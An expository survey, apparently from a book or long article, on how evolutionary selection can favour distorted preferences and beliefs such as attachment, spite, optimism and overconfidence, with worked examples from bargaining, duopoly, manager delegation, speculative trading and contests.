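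*Learning to Like What You Have* (Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler, 2003) explains the endowment effect in this way. The endowment effect is people's tendency to demand much more for an object they own than they would pay to get it. In one experiment, Kahneman and colleagues gave coffee mugs to half the students in a classroom, and those students valued the mugs about twice as highly as the rest did.

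In the model, a person who owns one unit of good x meets a person who owns one unit of good y, and each gets a higher material payoff from consuming some of both goods. An attached owner gets extra subjective utility from each unit of his own good that he keeps. The two trade according to the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of their gains over not trading. Attachment makes an owner less willing to give up his good, so his partner has to offer better terms, but it also leads him to keep more of it than is best for him.

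Suppose material payoff is √x + √y. Two traders with no special attachment to their own goods swap half of them and earn 1.414 each. If one trader gets an extra 0.2 in utility for each unit of his own good that he keeps, he keeps 60 percent of it and gets 47 percent of the other good. He earns 1.461 and his partner earns 1.359. If both are attached, they trade too little and earn 1.401 each. Attachment of this strength therefore raises a trader's payoff against either kind of partner, but everyone earns less when everyone has it than when no one does. Huck and colleagues prove for a wide class of payoff functions that slight attachment always yields a higher payoff than none, so a population without it is unstable.

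These traders know each other's tastes, at least by the time they settle on a deal. Huck and colleagues note that such results require either preferences that others can partly see or a small population, because hidden preferences in a large population lead back to Nash play. Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, similarly found that selection in the ultimatum game eliminates all toughness unless the proposer directly observes the responder's commitment to reject low offers. In a different game, where both sides make demands in two stages, toughness survived and could waste almost all the surplus.

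### Whether people have the motive

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe tried to identify the motive behind rejections using data from an earlier experiment by van Leeuwen and Alger. The experiment took place at Tilburg University with 136 people, mostly students. In its ultimatum games, the proposer could split 100 points equally or keep between 60 and 85. A responder who faced an unequal split could accept it or reject it, which left each player with 10 points.

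They fitted a utility function with a dislike of being behind, an attitude to being ahead, and a moral concern about what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Under this function, a person rejects positive offers if and only if she dislikes being behind, which they call spite. Moral concern can strengthen the tendency to reject but can't create it. Their preferred estimates, from 96 of the subjects, divide people into three groups:

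| Share of subjects | Dislike of being behind | Predicted dictator gift | Predicted response to very low offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0.28 | nothing | rejects |
| 29% | 0.13 | about 38% | rejects |
| 33% | about zero | about 10% | accepts |

The largest group resembles the vengeful type in the mini-game, since its members punish unfair treatment and give nothing away. The second group doesn't fit that model because its members are generous, unlike the mini-game's vengeful agents. The estimate of the second group's dislike of being behind is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.08.

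The estimated motive is weak even among those who reject. The two groups would refuse only offers below about 3 percent and 1.4 percent of the money, thresholds far too low to make a proposer offer half. In the original experiment, 81 percent of subjects accepted 15 points when the proposer kept 85, although rejecting would have lowered their own payoff by 5 points and the proposer's by 75. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe suggest that subjects were milder because they chose for both roles before learning which one they had. They treat their predictions as qualitative, and they cite another study that found an average rejection threshold of about 33 percent.

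Their conclusion about spite also depends on leaving intentions out of the utility function. An experiment by Falk and colleagues, which Berninghaus and colleagues describe, shows that intentions matter. Proposers could offer either 20 percent or one alternative, which varied between games. Responders rejected the 20 percent offer most often when the alternative was an equal split and least often when the alternative gave them nothing. Someone who only disliked getting less than the proposer would have responded to the 20 percent offer the same way in every game. Some responders rejected it even when the proposer had no kinder option, so anger at bad intentions isn't the only motive.

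Selection could work on such a taste through upbringing and imitation as well as through genes. In the experiment in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning of others’ preferences*, participants responded to ultimatum offers before and after learning another person's preferences. They picked up that person's aversion to inequality, which suggests that people can learn such a taste from others. For vengefulness to spread as it does in the mini-game, people would also have to copy those who earn more than their neighbors, which is a separate question.

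## Duopoly: overestimating the return on one's own effort

False beliefs can distort behavior, as can motives such as spite, guilt and resentment, and people often overestimate the return on their own efforts. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, cite evidence of overconfidence among judges, physicians, engineers, entrepreneurs and securities analysts. They show that selection can favor this mistake in a duopoly, a market with two sellers, and calculate how large a mistake it favors.

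In their model, an agent who takes action x while the other takes action y earns a material payoff of

(a − by − x)x.

The actions could be efforts, investments or quantities of a good. If they are quantities, the bracket is the profit on each unit, which falls as the agent sells more. The number b lies between −1 and 1 and measures how much the other's action matters. Each agent's activity hurts the other if b is positive and helps if b is negative. With a = 10 and b = 0.5, this is the earlier game of two people fishing one lake, so two payoff maximizers each choose 4 and earn 16.

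The return on an agent's own effort is a, but an agent of type t believes it is a + t. Optimists have a positive t and pessimists a negative t. Realists, whose t is zero, are the only payoff maximizers.

### An optimist meets a realist

An agent of type t tries to maximize (a + t − by − x)x, and the best reply to y is therefore (a + t − by)/2. Optimism raises the agent's action by t/2 against any given action of the other. If the other agent has type u, solving the two best replies together gives

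x = [2(a + t) − b(a + u)] / (4 − b²).

At a best reply, the agent expects a return per unit of a + t − by − x, which equals x. The actual return per unit is lower by t, so the agent's material payoff is x(x − t).

Suppose that b = 0.5 and an optimist with a bias of 0.53 meets a realist. If both were realists, each would choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. Instead, the optimist chooses 4.28 and the realist cuts back to 3.93, so his payoff rises to 16.07 and hers falls to 15.44. His extra effort would have lowered his payoff by 0.08 if she had stayed at 4, but her cutback adds 0.15.

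Larger biases change the balance between these two effects:

| Optimist's bias | Optimist's action | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Optimist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 16.00 |
| 0.1 | 4.05 | −0.003 | +0.027 | 16.02 |
| 0.5 | 4.27 | −0.07 | +0.14 | 16.07 |
| 1.0 | 4.53 | −0.28 | +0.30 | 16.02 |
| 1.5 | 4.80 | −0.64 | +0.48 | 15.84 |

The direct loss grows with the square of the bias, while the indirect gain grows roughly in proportion to it. Optimism is no longer beneficial against a realist once the bias exceeds about 1.07.

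The best bias against a realist is 0.54, which leads the optimist to choose 4.29. A realist would make the same choice as a Stackelberg leader, who moves first and lets his rival respond. The optimist gets the leader's payoff without moving first, because his rival knows that the bias will make him choose a higher level and adjusts to it.

The realist doesn't necessarily have to know what the optimist believes. Heifetz and colleagues point out that in this game, agents who respond to each other's last action converge on the equilibrium. If both start at 4, the optimist moves to 4.26, the realist responds with 3.93, and the optimist then settles at about 4.28. A pair who deal with each other repeatedly could therefore reach the equilibrium without either knowing what the other believes.

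But repeated dealings also give the optimist a chance to find out that he is wrong. He expects to earn 18.32 from this match and gets 16.07. If he learned from the shortfall, he would become a realist and lose his advantage, but in the model he cannot learn. Heifetz and colleagues treat this as a prediction as much as an assumption. They suggest that selection might explain why people cling to beliefs despite contrary evidence and look for information that confirms what they already think. On this account, selection favors both the error and some resistance to correcting it. Such resistance would be useful given these payoffs, but that doesn't show that people's stubbornness arose for this reason.

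### The bias that survives

So far the optimist has met only realists. If optimism spreads, he will increasingly meet other optimists, and his best bias may change.

Raising t slightly changes an agent's material payoff at the rate

(b²x − 2t) / (4 − b²).

This is zero when t = b²x/2, so the best bias depends on how active the agent is in equilibrium. When everyone has the same bias, everyone chooses x = (a + t)/(2 + b). Substituting this into the condition gives the one bias that is a best response to itself:

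t* = b²a / (4 + 2b − b²).

With a = 10 and b = 0.5, t* is about 0.53. In a population with this bias, everyone chooses 4.21 and earns 15.51. They would all earn more if they were all realists, but a lone realist among them would earn only 15.44. Her accurate belief lets her choose the best reply to an optimist, but that reply is to choose less than the optimist does.

This shows that a population of optimists can resist a few realists. Earlier work on preference evolution had mostly left open the separate question of whether a population would become optimistic in the first place. Heifetz and colleagues answer it by eliminating types that do worse than some other type against every possible opponent.

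Suppose the population starts with every bias from −5 to 5. The best bias is 0.63 against the most pessimistic opponent, whose bias is −5, and 0.45 against the most optimistic, whose bias is 5. Against anyone in between, the best bias lies between these two values. A realist therefore earns less than an agent with a bias of 0.45 against every opponent, and an agent with a bias of 2 always earns less than one with a bias of 0.63. Selection eliminates biases outside the range from 0.45 to 0.63. Once those biases are rare, almost all opponents fall within that range, and the best biases against them lie between 0.525 and 0.528. Further rounds of elimination shrink the range to t*.

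The proof that selection follows these steps relies on growth rates. If one type earns more than another against every opponent that is still common, then under any payoff-monotonic process it eventually grows faster by at least some fixed margin, so the ratio of their numbers rises exponentially. Heifetz and colleagues conclude that the whole population converges to t* under any such process that meets their regularity conditions, whatever the initial distribution of biases.

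That result requires every bias in the range to be present at the start, however small its share. It also requires each pair of types to have only one equilibrium, and the rounds of elimination to end at a single type. The duopoly meets the last two conditions, but many games do not. In those games, selection still removes the types that the rounds eliminate, but it may leave several others.

Selection favors less optimism when agents sometimes have no effect on each other. Heifetz and colleagues add encounters in which b is zero, so the agent's payoff depends only on its own action, and a bias of t lowers that payoff by t²/4. If half of all encounters are of this kind and b is 0.5 in the rest, the surviving bias falls from 0.53 to 0.26. If nine in ten are, it falls to 0.05. It reaches zero only when agents never affect each other.

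### Why the sign of b doesn't matter

When b is negative, the agents are more like partners than rivals, because each one's effort raises the return on the other's. With b = −0.5, two realists each choose 6.67 and earn 44.4. Optimism again spreads through the population, and the surviving bias is now about 0.91. When everyone has that bias, each agent chooses 7.27 and earns 46.3, so this time optimism makes everyone better off.

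The direction follows from two facts about the game. When b is positive, actions are strategic substitutes, so an optimist's extra activity leads the other to do less, and he gains because her activity was hurting him. When b is negative, actions are strategic complements, so the other does more, and he gains because her activity helps him. Heifetz and colleagues turn this into a general rule. For games that meet their conditions, the surviving distortion has the same sign as the product of three quantities:

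- the effect of the other's action on one's own payoff, which is −bx here;
- the cross-derivative, or the effect of the other's action on the return to doing slightly more oneself, which is −b;
- the effect of the distortion on one's own urge to do more, which is 1 for optimism.

The product is b²x, which is positive for any b other than zero. (The printed article gives the cross-derivative as b. This is a slip, because the rule would then predict pessimism and contradict the article's own result.)

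For altruism, the last quantity depends on the sign of b. Suppose an agent adds some fraction of the other's material payoff to its own utility, with a negative fraction for spite. When b is positive, extra activity harms the other, so an altruist wants to do less, and when b is negative, it helps, so an altruist wants to do more. The product of the three quantities then has the opposite sign to b, so selection favors spite between rivals and altruism between partners.

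The surviving fraction is −b/(2 + b). For b = 0.5, this is a spite of 0.2, so the fisher who subtracted half of his neighbor's payoff couldn't take over the lake because he was more spiteful than selection favors. For b = −0.5, it is an altruism of one third. Heifetz and colleagues report that Bester and Güth, Bolle, and Possajennikov had already shown that these values are evolutionarily stable. They add a proof of convergence from any starting mix, but only for b between −0.5 and 0.4, excluding zero.

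The same material game can therefore produce an optimistic population or a spiteful one, depending on which kind of distortion the analyst allows to vary. Once the kind is fixed, the calculation determines the size of the bias, but it gives no reason to expect overconfident fishermen rather than spiteful ones.

How much selection cares about the bias depends heavily on b:

| b | Surviving bias | Payoff if all are realists | Payoff of a lone optimist | Payoff if all are optimists |
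|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.62 | 11.89 | 12.70 | 9.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 16.00 | 16.07 | 15.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 22.68 | 22.68 | 22.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.91 | 44.44 | 44.64 | 46.28 |
| −0.9 | 5.83 | 82.64 | 88.15 | 123.18 |

When the two firms barely affect each other, the advantage almost disappears. At b = 0.1, the lone optimist gains about 0.00014 on a payoff of more than 22. This is enough in the model because the population is infinitely large and luck averages out. In a real population, chance would outweigh such a small difference for a very long time. One could hope to observe the effect among close rivals and close partners.

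Population size matters in another way when b is negative. The lone optimist at b = −0.5 earns 44.64, but the realist he meets earns 46.08, because she benefits from his effort without overexerting herself. In a large population optimism still spreads, since almost all realists meet other realists and earn 44.44. If the two of them were the entire population, her higher payoff would make realism spread instead. The same small-group effect allowed vengeful responders to spread in the ultimatum game, but here it works against the distortion.

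### What holds in almost every game

In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz and colleagues prove that some distortion benefits its owner in almost every game where players adjust their actions continuously and payoffs change smoothly. The result doesn't depend on the duopoly's convenient payoff function. Each player has a family of possible distortions, whose degree can be positive, negative or zero, with zero meaning payoff maximization. One such family includes altruism and spite, and another includes optimism and pessimism.

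Suppose that both players start as payoff maximizers and one of them acquires a slight distortion. His material payoff then changes at a rate equal to

(effect of his action on his payoff) × (change in his action)
+ (effect of her action on his payoff) × (change in her action).

The top line is the direct effect and the bottom line the indirect effect. At an interior equilibrium, where no player is at the limit of what it can do, a payoff maximizer's payoff curve is flat, as it was on the lake, so the direct effect is zero to first order. In the duopoly, the indirect effect equals −bx times −b/(4 − b²), or about 0.27 per unit of bias when b = 0.5.

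If the indirect effect isn't zero, a small distortion in one direction or the other must raise its owner's payoff. The indirect effect is almost never zero. With one action per player, an equilibrium is a pair of actions that satisfies two equations, one for each player's best reply. An indirect effect of zero would add a third equation. Three equations in two unknowns normally have no solution, and when they do have one, a slight change in the payoffs usually removes it. Heifetz and colleagues make this argument rigorous for any number of dimensions.

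Selection therefore cannot make the population converge to payoff maximizers. If it did, nearly everyone would eventually be close to a payoff maximizer, and some slightly distorted type would earn more against them than a payoff maximizer does. That type was present from the start, so it would keep growing relative to the payoff maximizers, which contradicts convergence. This argument doesn't show where the population goes instead, or whether it settles anywhere. It also doesn't imply that payoff maximizers die out, as they do in the duopoly.

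### What "almost every" means

The theorem comes in two versions, with different definitions of "almost every." In one, games and distortions come from a collection whose members are each specified by a fixed number of parameters, such as all duopolies with some a and b plus a few additional terms. The collection must allow small changes to how each player's payoff depends on each action and on certain products of the actions. The combinations for which the result holds then form an open set of full measure. "Open" means that if the result holds for one combination, it also holds for all sufficiently similar ones. "Full measure" means that the exceptions take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area in a plane.

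The other version covers all sufficiently smooth payoffs and distortions at once. No finite list of numbers can describe these, and such a large space has no natural notion of volume, so Heifetz and colleagues use a substitute called prevalence. Here it means that adding random amounts of a few simple terms to any game and any distortions produces, with probability one, a version for which the result holds. They considered a looser, purely topological definition unsatisfactory because an open set can come arbitrarily close to every point while taking up hardly any volume.

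"Almost every game" thus refers to the space of possible payoff functions, and real situations may be exceptions more often than games drawn at random from that space. A game with b = 0 is an exception. So is the competitive market in Alchian and Friedman's argument, if no seller is large enough to affect the others. Another exception is a pair of players with identical material payoffs who already coordinate on the best outcome. Neither can gain by changing the other's behavior, so no distortion can help. Exact common interest has probability zero in a random draw, but people sometimes design institutions to come close to it. When a game is close to an exception, the theorem still applies, but the advantage may be as small as it was at b = 0.1.

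### Where the proof stops

The argument depends on small distortions producing small changes in action. If players have only a few actions, a slight distortion may not change what anyone does, as with guilt below the threshold in the trust game. Payoffs then stay the same, so selection can't act on the distortion. Distortions may still matter in such games, but proving it requires comparing large changes. Heifetz and colleagues note that Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya did this for symmetric games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

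Equilibria at the edge of the possible range cause the same difficulty. Suppose the authorities cap effort on the lake at 3.8. Two realists would both like to fish more than that, so both fish at the cap. An optimist would like to fish even more but can't, and a slight pessimist would still fish at the cap, so they all earn the same. If players make several choices at once and only some of those choices are at their limits, the argument still applies to the others.

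Some games have so many equilibria that we can't say how a distortion changes behavior. When two people interact indefinitely, for example, a continuum of outcomes can be in equilibrium. The analyst must then decide which equilibrium the players move to after a slight distortion, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions. Heifetz and colleagues see this as a general failure of prediction, not as evidence for payoff maximization. Games with no equilibrium in definite actions satisfy the theorem only trivially, since there is no such equilibrium at which to test it.

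The theorem also assumes that players see each other's preferences, or at least behave as if they did. In the duopoly, realism still doesn't take over when players get only a noisy signal of each other's type, but the paper has no general theorem for that case.

### Owners who hire a manager with another goal

Economists who study firms found the same algebra by another route. Suppose that the owner of a firm doesn't choose its output herself but hires a manager, and pays him according to profit plus a bonus of t for each unit sold. The manager then maximizes

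(a − by − x)x + tx,

which is the same expression that an optimist with bias t maximizes. He knows the true value of a, but he acts as though it were higher. A rival who learns about the contract cuts back, just as she would when facing an optimist.

In *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, Potters and Yang (2019) trace this textbook case to work by John Vickers in 1985 and to two articles from 1987. In one of these, *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) found that when firms compete on quantity, each owner pays the manager more for additional production than it adds to profit. The owners in their model write the contracts deliberately, whereas in the evolutionary model nobody chooses the bias and the types that earn less disappear. Both processes lead to the same t* because in each case it is the bias that earns the most material payoff against an opponent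 who also has it.

With a = 10 and b = 0.5, an owner who can offer either profit-based pay or the 0.53 bonus faces these profits, before paying the manager:

| | Rival pays for profit only | Rival pays the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for profit only | 16.00 | 15.44 |
| Pay the bonus | 16.07 | 15.51 |

Offering the bonus raises an owner's profit whatever her rival does, so both owners offer it, and both earn less than if neither had. Customers benefit because total output rises from 8 to 8.42. Sklivas (1987) similarly found that firms competing on quantity come closer to perfect competition when owners choose their managers' incentives this way.

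If firms compete on price, the result reverses. Suppose a firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells 10 − p + r/2 units and has no production costs. Its profit is (10 + r/2 − p)p, which is the duopoly payoff with b = −0.5 and prices as the actions. Each owner now wants a manager who overvalues a high price, because the rival will then raise its price too. An owner can create this incentive by deducting 0.91 from the manager's pay for every unit sold. If both owners do this, prices rise from 6.67 to 7.27 and profits from 44.4 to 46.3. Two firms that openly fixed prices would charge 10 and earn 50. This fits Fershtman and Judd's finding that price-setting managers receive less than the marginal profit on their sales, and Sklivas's finding that such firms behave more collusively.

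The size of these adjustments depends on what owners know when they write the contracts. Fershtman and Judd found that uncertainty about future costs brings managers' incentives closer to profit maximization, while a correlation between the two firms' costs moves them further away.

Heifetz and colleagues observe that their theorem extends the point far beyond oligopoly. If we read a distorted preference as the goal of a hired delegate, such as a manager, a lawyer or a program, then in almost every game of the kind they study, the owner would earn more with some delegate who has a different goal than with one who shares the owner's. The same limits apply as in the proof, including the requirement that the other side can see what the delegate wants.

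### Do owners actually do this?

In an experiment reported in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2004), owners in a quantity-setting duopoly chose whether to base their managers' contracts on profit alone or add a sales bonus. Theory predicts that owners will add the bonus, but they rarely did. They had good reason, because managers with different contracts didn't play the predicted equilibrium against each other.

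As in the lake example, the advantage disappears if the other side doesn't cut back. If the rival's manager keeps producing 4, a manager with the bonus chooses 4.26 and earns his owner 15.93, less than the 16 she would get without the bonus. The experiment covered one form of delegation in one market, but it tested the step the argument depends on.

Evidence from actual firms is mixed. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* and its successors imply that managers' pay should reward or penalize sales depending on how firms compete. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tested a model of this kind on pay data and did not confirm its predictions. It found that the effects of profits and sales on pay varied greatly across firms and industries.

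*Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021) has a better test, because a change in the law altered what rivals could see. In 2006 the United States began to require publicly traded firms to disclose more about how they pay their executives. Large firms that compete on quantity responded by adding revenue-based pay for their chief executives, while smaller firms and firms that compete on price didn't. Revenue doesn't subtract costs, so this pay encourages more output than profit-based pay would. The change in pay coincided with higher spending on production and lower margins, as the theory predicts when both sides become more aggressive. Other things may have changed for these firms at the same time, but the timing fits contracts meant to make rivals back down, because those work only if rivals can see them, whereas a contract meant only to motivate an executive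 should work equally well in secret.

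## Traders and contestants who overrate themselves

An owner who wants an aggressive manager can pay him for sales, or she can hire someone who overrates his judgment. Kyle and Wang (1997) studied the second option for investment funds in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*. They showed that an overconfident trader can earn more than his rational rival and more than he would earn if he were rational.

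### Two traders with the same tip

Two large traders, one rational and one overconfident, receive the same private signal about an asset's value. The signal equals the true value plus a random error, so the rational trader moves his estimate only part of the way toward it. The overconfident trader thinks the errors are smaller than they are, so he moves his estimate too far. Each trader knows how the other interprets the signal, but neither changes his own interpretation as a result.

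A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose the signal is $20 above the market price, and a correct reading puts the asset's value $12 above the price. If the error has two thirds of the variance of the asset's value, a trader who thinks the signal is twice as precise as it is will arrive at $15. Each thousand shares that either trader buys pushes the price up by $1. A trader who buys x thousand shares while the other buys y thousand makes an average profit, in thousands of dollars, of

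(12 − x − y)x.

A trader's profit has the same form as the duopoly payoff. Two rational traders buy 4,000 shares each and make $16,000 each. If one trader is instead overconfident, he buys 6,000. His rational rival knows this will drive up the price, so she buys only 3,000. The price rises by $9, which leaves $3 of profit per share, so he makes $18,000 while she makes $9,000.

If she had kept buying 4,000 shares, his 6,000 would have earned him only $12,000. The direct effect of his overconfidence is therefore a loss of $4,000, but he gains $6,000 because she buys fewer shares. A rational trader who could buy first would also choose 6,000 shares.

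The advantage disappears if the trader is too confident. A trader who read the signal as $18 would buy 8,000 shares against a rational rival and make $16,000, the same as a rational trader would. A more confident trader would make less.

Now suppose that two funds each choose a manager, either a rational one or one who reads the signal as $15:

| Fund's average profit ($ thousands) | Rival fund's manager is rational | Rival fund's manager is overconfident |
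|---|---|---|
| Rational manager | 16 | 9 |
| Overconfident manager | 18 | 10 |

A fund earns more with an overconfident manager whatever the other fund does. Both funds therefore hire one, and each makes $10,000, though each would have made $16,000 if neither had. Kyle and Wang found this outcome for some parameter values but not all. For example, if overconfident managers read the signal as $18, two of them would buy until no profit was left.

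The example assumes that each purchase moves the price by a fixed amount. The funds' incentives are the same if dealers who know what kinds of traders they face set that amount so as to break even on average.

*On the Survival of Overconfident Traders in a Competitive Securities Market* (Hirshleifer and Luo, 2000) discusses Kyle and Wang's model alongside two others that rely on the same mechanism. Benos (1998) examined traders whose signals are only partly correlated, and Fischer and Verrecchia studied traders who overreact to new information. In all three models, trading more aggressively lowers a trader's profit unless other informed traders know about it and respond. The informed traders must also be large enough as a group to move prices. Benos attributed his result to a first-mover advantage, not to excessive risk-taking.

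### Claiming what nobody contests

Overconfidence can also raise an agent's payoff when nobody else notices it. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, modeled two rivals who each decide whether to claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, he gets r at no cost. If both claim it, they fight, each pays c, and the stronger one gets r. If neither claims it, neither gets anything. An agent's average payoff is

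(chance of winning a fight) × (r − c)
− (chance of losing a fight) × c
+ (chance of claiming unopposed) × r.

Each agent claims the resource if he thinks he is the stronger of the two. He misjudges his rival's strength by ε, and is equally likely to guess too high or too low. He also adds a bias k when judging his own strength, where k is positive if he is overconfident and negative if he is underconfident. His rival can't see k and so can't respond to it.

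When r/c is greater than 3/2, the only equilibrium is a population in which everyone overrates himself by exactly ε, and agents with any other bias earn less if they enter. When r/c is less than 1/3, a population that underrates itself by ε is stable. Between these values, overconfident and underconfident agents can coexist, and an unbiased population is also possible if the errors are small enough.

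Johnson and Fowler also simulated errors whose sizes follow a bell curve. Selection then favors overconfidence when r/c is above about 0.7 and underconfidence when it is below. Unbiased agents persist only when r/c is exactly at that threshold. Selection favors a stronger bias when agents are more uncertain about their rivals.

For a worked case of the simpler version, let r = 2, c = 1 and ε = 1, and let the difference in strength between two random rivals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average payoffs are:

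| | Against an unbiased rival | Against an overconfident rival |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased (k = 0) | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Overconfident (k = 1) | 0.85 | 0.52 |

The overconfident agent earns 0.19 more than an unbiased agent against either kind of rival, because he makes some claims that the unbiased agent would not. In 17 percent of meetings, he is slightly stronger but has overestimated his rival, and without the bias he would have walked away. In half of these meetings the rival makes no claim, so he gets 2 without a fight, and in the other half he fights, wins and nets 1. In another 7 percent of meetings, he is clearly weaker but has underestimated his rival, so he fights, is beaten and loses 1.

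The overconfident contestant gains mostly from unopposed claims to things that would otherwise have gone to nobody, which add 0.17 to his average payoff. The extra fights he wins add 0.09, and the extra fights he loses subtract 0.07. Kyle and Wang's trader benefits because his rival backs down from a known aggressor, whereas the contestant's rival would have stayed out anyway.

Everyone is worse off once the bias has spread, as with spite in the lake example. The average payoff falls from 0.66 to 0.52, and the share of meetings that end in a fight rises from 17 to 48 percent.

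An unbiased newcomer does worse than these overconfident residents whenever r/c is above about 0.9. The stricter limit of 3/2 comes from an underconfident newcomer, who claims only when he thinks he is far ahead and so never loses a fight. The residents can keep him out only if the resource is valuable enough to make up for the fights they lose. Overconfidence also does better when fights do the winner little harm. In the bell-curve version, the threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.45 if a fight harms the winner only a fifth as much as the loser.

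These contestants have fixed strength, but real ones can also choose how hard to try. A contestant who thinks he is ahead might relax. Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players*, identify a new mechanism by which overconfidence can instead increase effort. But more effort doesn't necessarily mean a higher payoff, because effort itself subtracts from the payoff and may lead others to try harder.

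### A biased belief or a bold rule

Spite directly lowered an agent's payoff in the lake example, but overconfidence directly raises it in Johnson and Fowler's contest, because their unbiased agent does not maximize his payoff. He claims the resource when he thinks he is stronger and not otherwise, whatever its value r and the cost of a fight c. When r is twice c, he would do better to claim even when he seems slightly weaker.

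He could do that without any false belief. Suppose an agent judges his own strength correctly and claims unless he seems to be more than 1 behind. He makes the same choices as an agent who overrates himself by 1 and claims when he seems to be ahead. Both earn 0.52 among overconfident rivals, so selection in this model favors neither over the other.

The central difficulty for evolutionary explanations of biased belief is distinguishing a bias in thinking from a bias in outcomes. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, argued that explanations based on overestimating one's chances in a conflict neglect this distinction. They added that evidence about a cognitive bias is hard to collect because only the affected individual experiences it. In their view, a proper theory may have to model how the mechanisms that produce behavior evolved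 and what limits those mechanisms impose.

The dispute extends to error management theory, which proposes that people evolved to make the less harmful of two possible mistakes more often. McKay and Efferson admire the theory but find existing accounts vague about what counts as a bias. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* models belief formation and choice separately. When one mistake is more harmful than the other, decision makers need less certainty to choose the safer option, however they formed their beliefs, and even a small difference in harm has a large effect. Their beliefs move toward the truth on average unless a strong enough cognitive bias pushes them the other way.

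Johnson and Fowler took up the same question with two other researchers in *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013), published in the same journal issue as the criticism by Marshall and colleagues. They grant that an agent who could accurately estimate possible losses and their probabilities could act cautiously without holding false beliefs, just as a person can look carefully before crossing a street without overestimating the number of cars. But they argue that people often lack the information for such estimates and would make mistakes in processing it. A biased belief might take fewer resources to run, be quicker to use or evolve more easily from existing mental machinery. Selection might also favor it as an immediate improvement if a population could reach a better solution only by passing through worse ones.

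These are reasons to expect a shortcut, but the shortcut needn't be a false belief. An inherited rule such as "claim unless you are clearly outmatched" would be just as fast and, like the bias, would need only one number. Johnson and colleagues also cite neuroscience research suggesting that biases are often cognitive and not merely behavioral. Such evidence could help settle whether the shortcut is a false belief or a behavioral rule, which the contest model can't do.

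The model is also hard to apply to humans. *Overconfidence is universal?* points out that it produces underconfidence as well as overconfidence, depending on the ratio of benefits to costs. Johnson and Fowler could only speculate that this ratio was high enough during human evolution to favor overconfidence. Jefferson likewise argues that error management theory is hard to reconcile with the data on unrealistic optimism, and that some of the evidence contradicts it.

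### Markets where nobody can move the others

Economists who study large markets have reached nearly the opposite conclusion about false beliefs. In their models, traders repeatedly bet against each other and reinvest their winnings, so selection works through wealth.

Suppose two traders start with equal wealth and bet on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. One believes the correct figure, and the other believes it is 80 percent. Each divides all his wealth between heads and tails in proportion to his beliefs, which is the best plan for someone who values each doubling of wealth equally. The odds adjust until the bets balance.

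Each flip multiplies the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the overconfident trader's by the probability the accurate trader gave the result, divided by the probability the other gave it. That is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, after heads and 0.4/0.2, or 2, after tails. The overconfident trader gains relative to the accurate one on most flips, but he loses far more on each tail than he gains on each head. After 20 flips with 12 heads, the accurate trader is about 8 times as rich as the other. After 100 flips with 60 heads, he is about 35,000 times as rich.

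The overconfident trader's bets change the odds here, but he can't intimidate the accurate trader, who still puts 60 percent of his wealth on heads.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved in 1992 that correct beliefs come to dominate the market when traders have preferences like these. Alvaro Sandroni (2000) let traders decide how much to save and showed that the result holds for a wide range of attitudes to risk. Heifetz and colleagues say his result justifies rational expectations, the assumption that people in markets forecast as accurately as their information allows.

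Both results require complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible event. Blume and Easley (2006) showed that in these markets, if the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds, traders' long-run survival depends only on their beliefs and patience. Among equally patient traders, the market favors the one whose beliefs are closest to the truth. A patient trader with somewhat wrong beliefs may still outlast an accurate one who spends too much. When markets are incomplete, accurate beliefs no longer guarantee success even among equally patient traders, because traders can't bet against some mistakes and a false belief may happen to make a trader save more.

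### Earning more by bearing more risk

Bradford De Long and his co-authors found two other ways for mistaken traders to survive, and neither requires a trader large enough to influence a rival. In their 1991 model, some traders underestimate risk and therefore hold more of the risky asset. That asset earns more on average, so these traders can outperform rational ones.

Their 1990 model concerns noise traders, who act on information that has nothing to do with an asset's value. They make prices harder to predict, and the added risk discourages rational traders from betting against them. The noise traders bear most of the risk they create, so they may earn a higher return.

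Mistaken traders can also move prices against themselves. In Hirshleifer and Luo's example, enthusiastic investors drove TheGlobe.com's shares from $9 to $97 within hours on their first day of trading, November 13, 1998, and the price had fallen by about a third by the end of the day. The 1991 model leaves out this effect, so they built a model market that includes it. They also removed the usual reward for holding risky assets.

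Their rational and overconfident traders see the same signal and are too small to affect the price individually. A third group buys and sells for unrelated reasons and pushes the price away from the asset's true value. Overconfident traders take larger positions against these errors and so earn more. When there are too many of them, however, their combined trades push the price too far, and rational traders profit by taking the other side. The population settles where the overconfident share is

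a²V₁V₂V₃ / (V₄ − V₂),

or at 100 percent if the formula gives 1 or more. Here a measures how much traders dislike risk. V₁ is the variance of the unrelated trading, V₂ is what overconfident traders think the variance of the signal's error is, V₃ is the variance of the asset's value, and V₄ is the true variance of the signal's error.

If a, V₃ and V₄ are all 1 and V₁ and V₂ are both 0.5, half of these traders end up overconfident. Doubling the unrelated trading eliminates the rational traders. If the overconfident traders instead thought the error variance was only 0.25, their share would fall to one sixth, because stronger overconfidence moves the price against them sooner.

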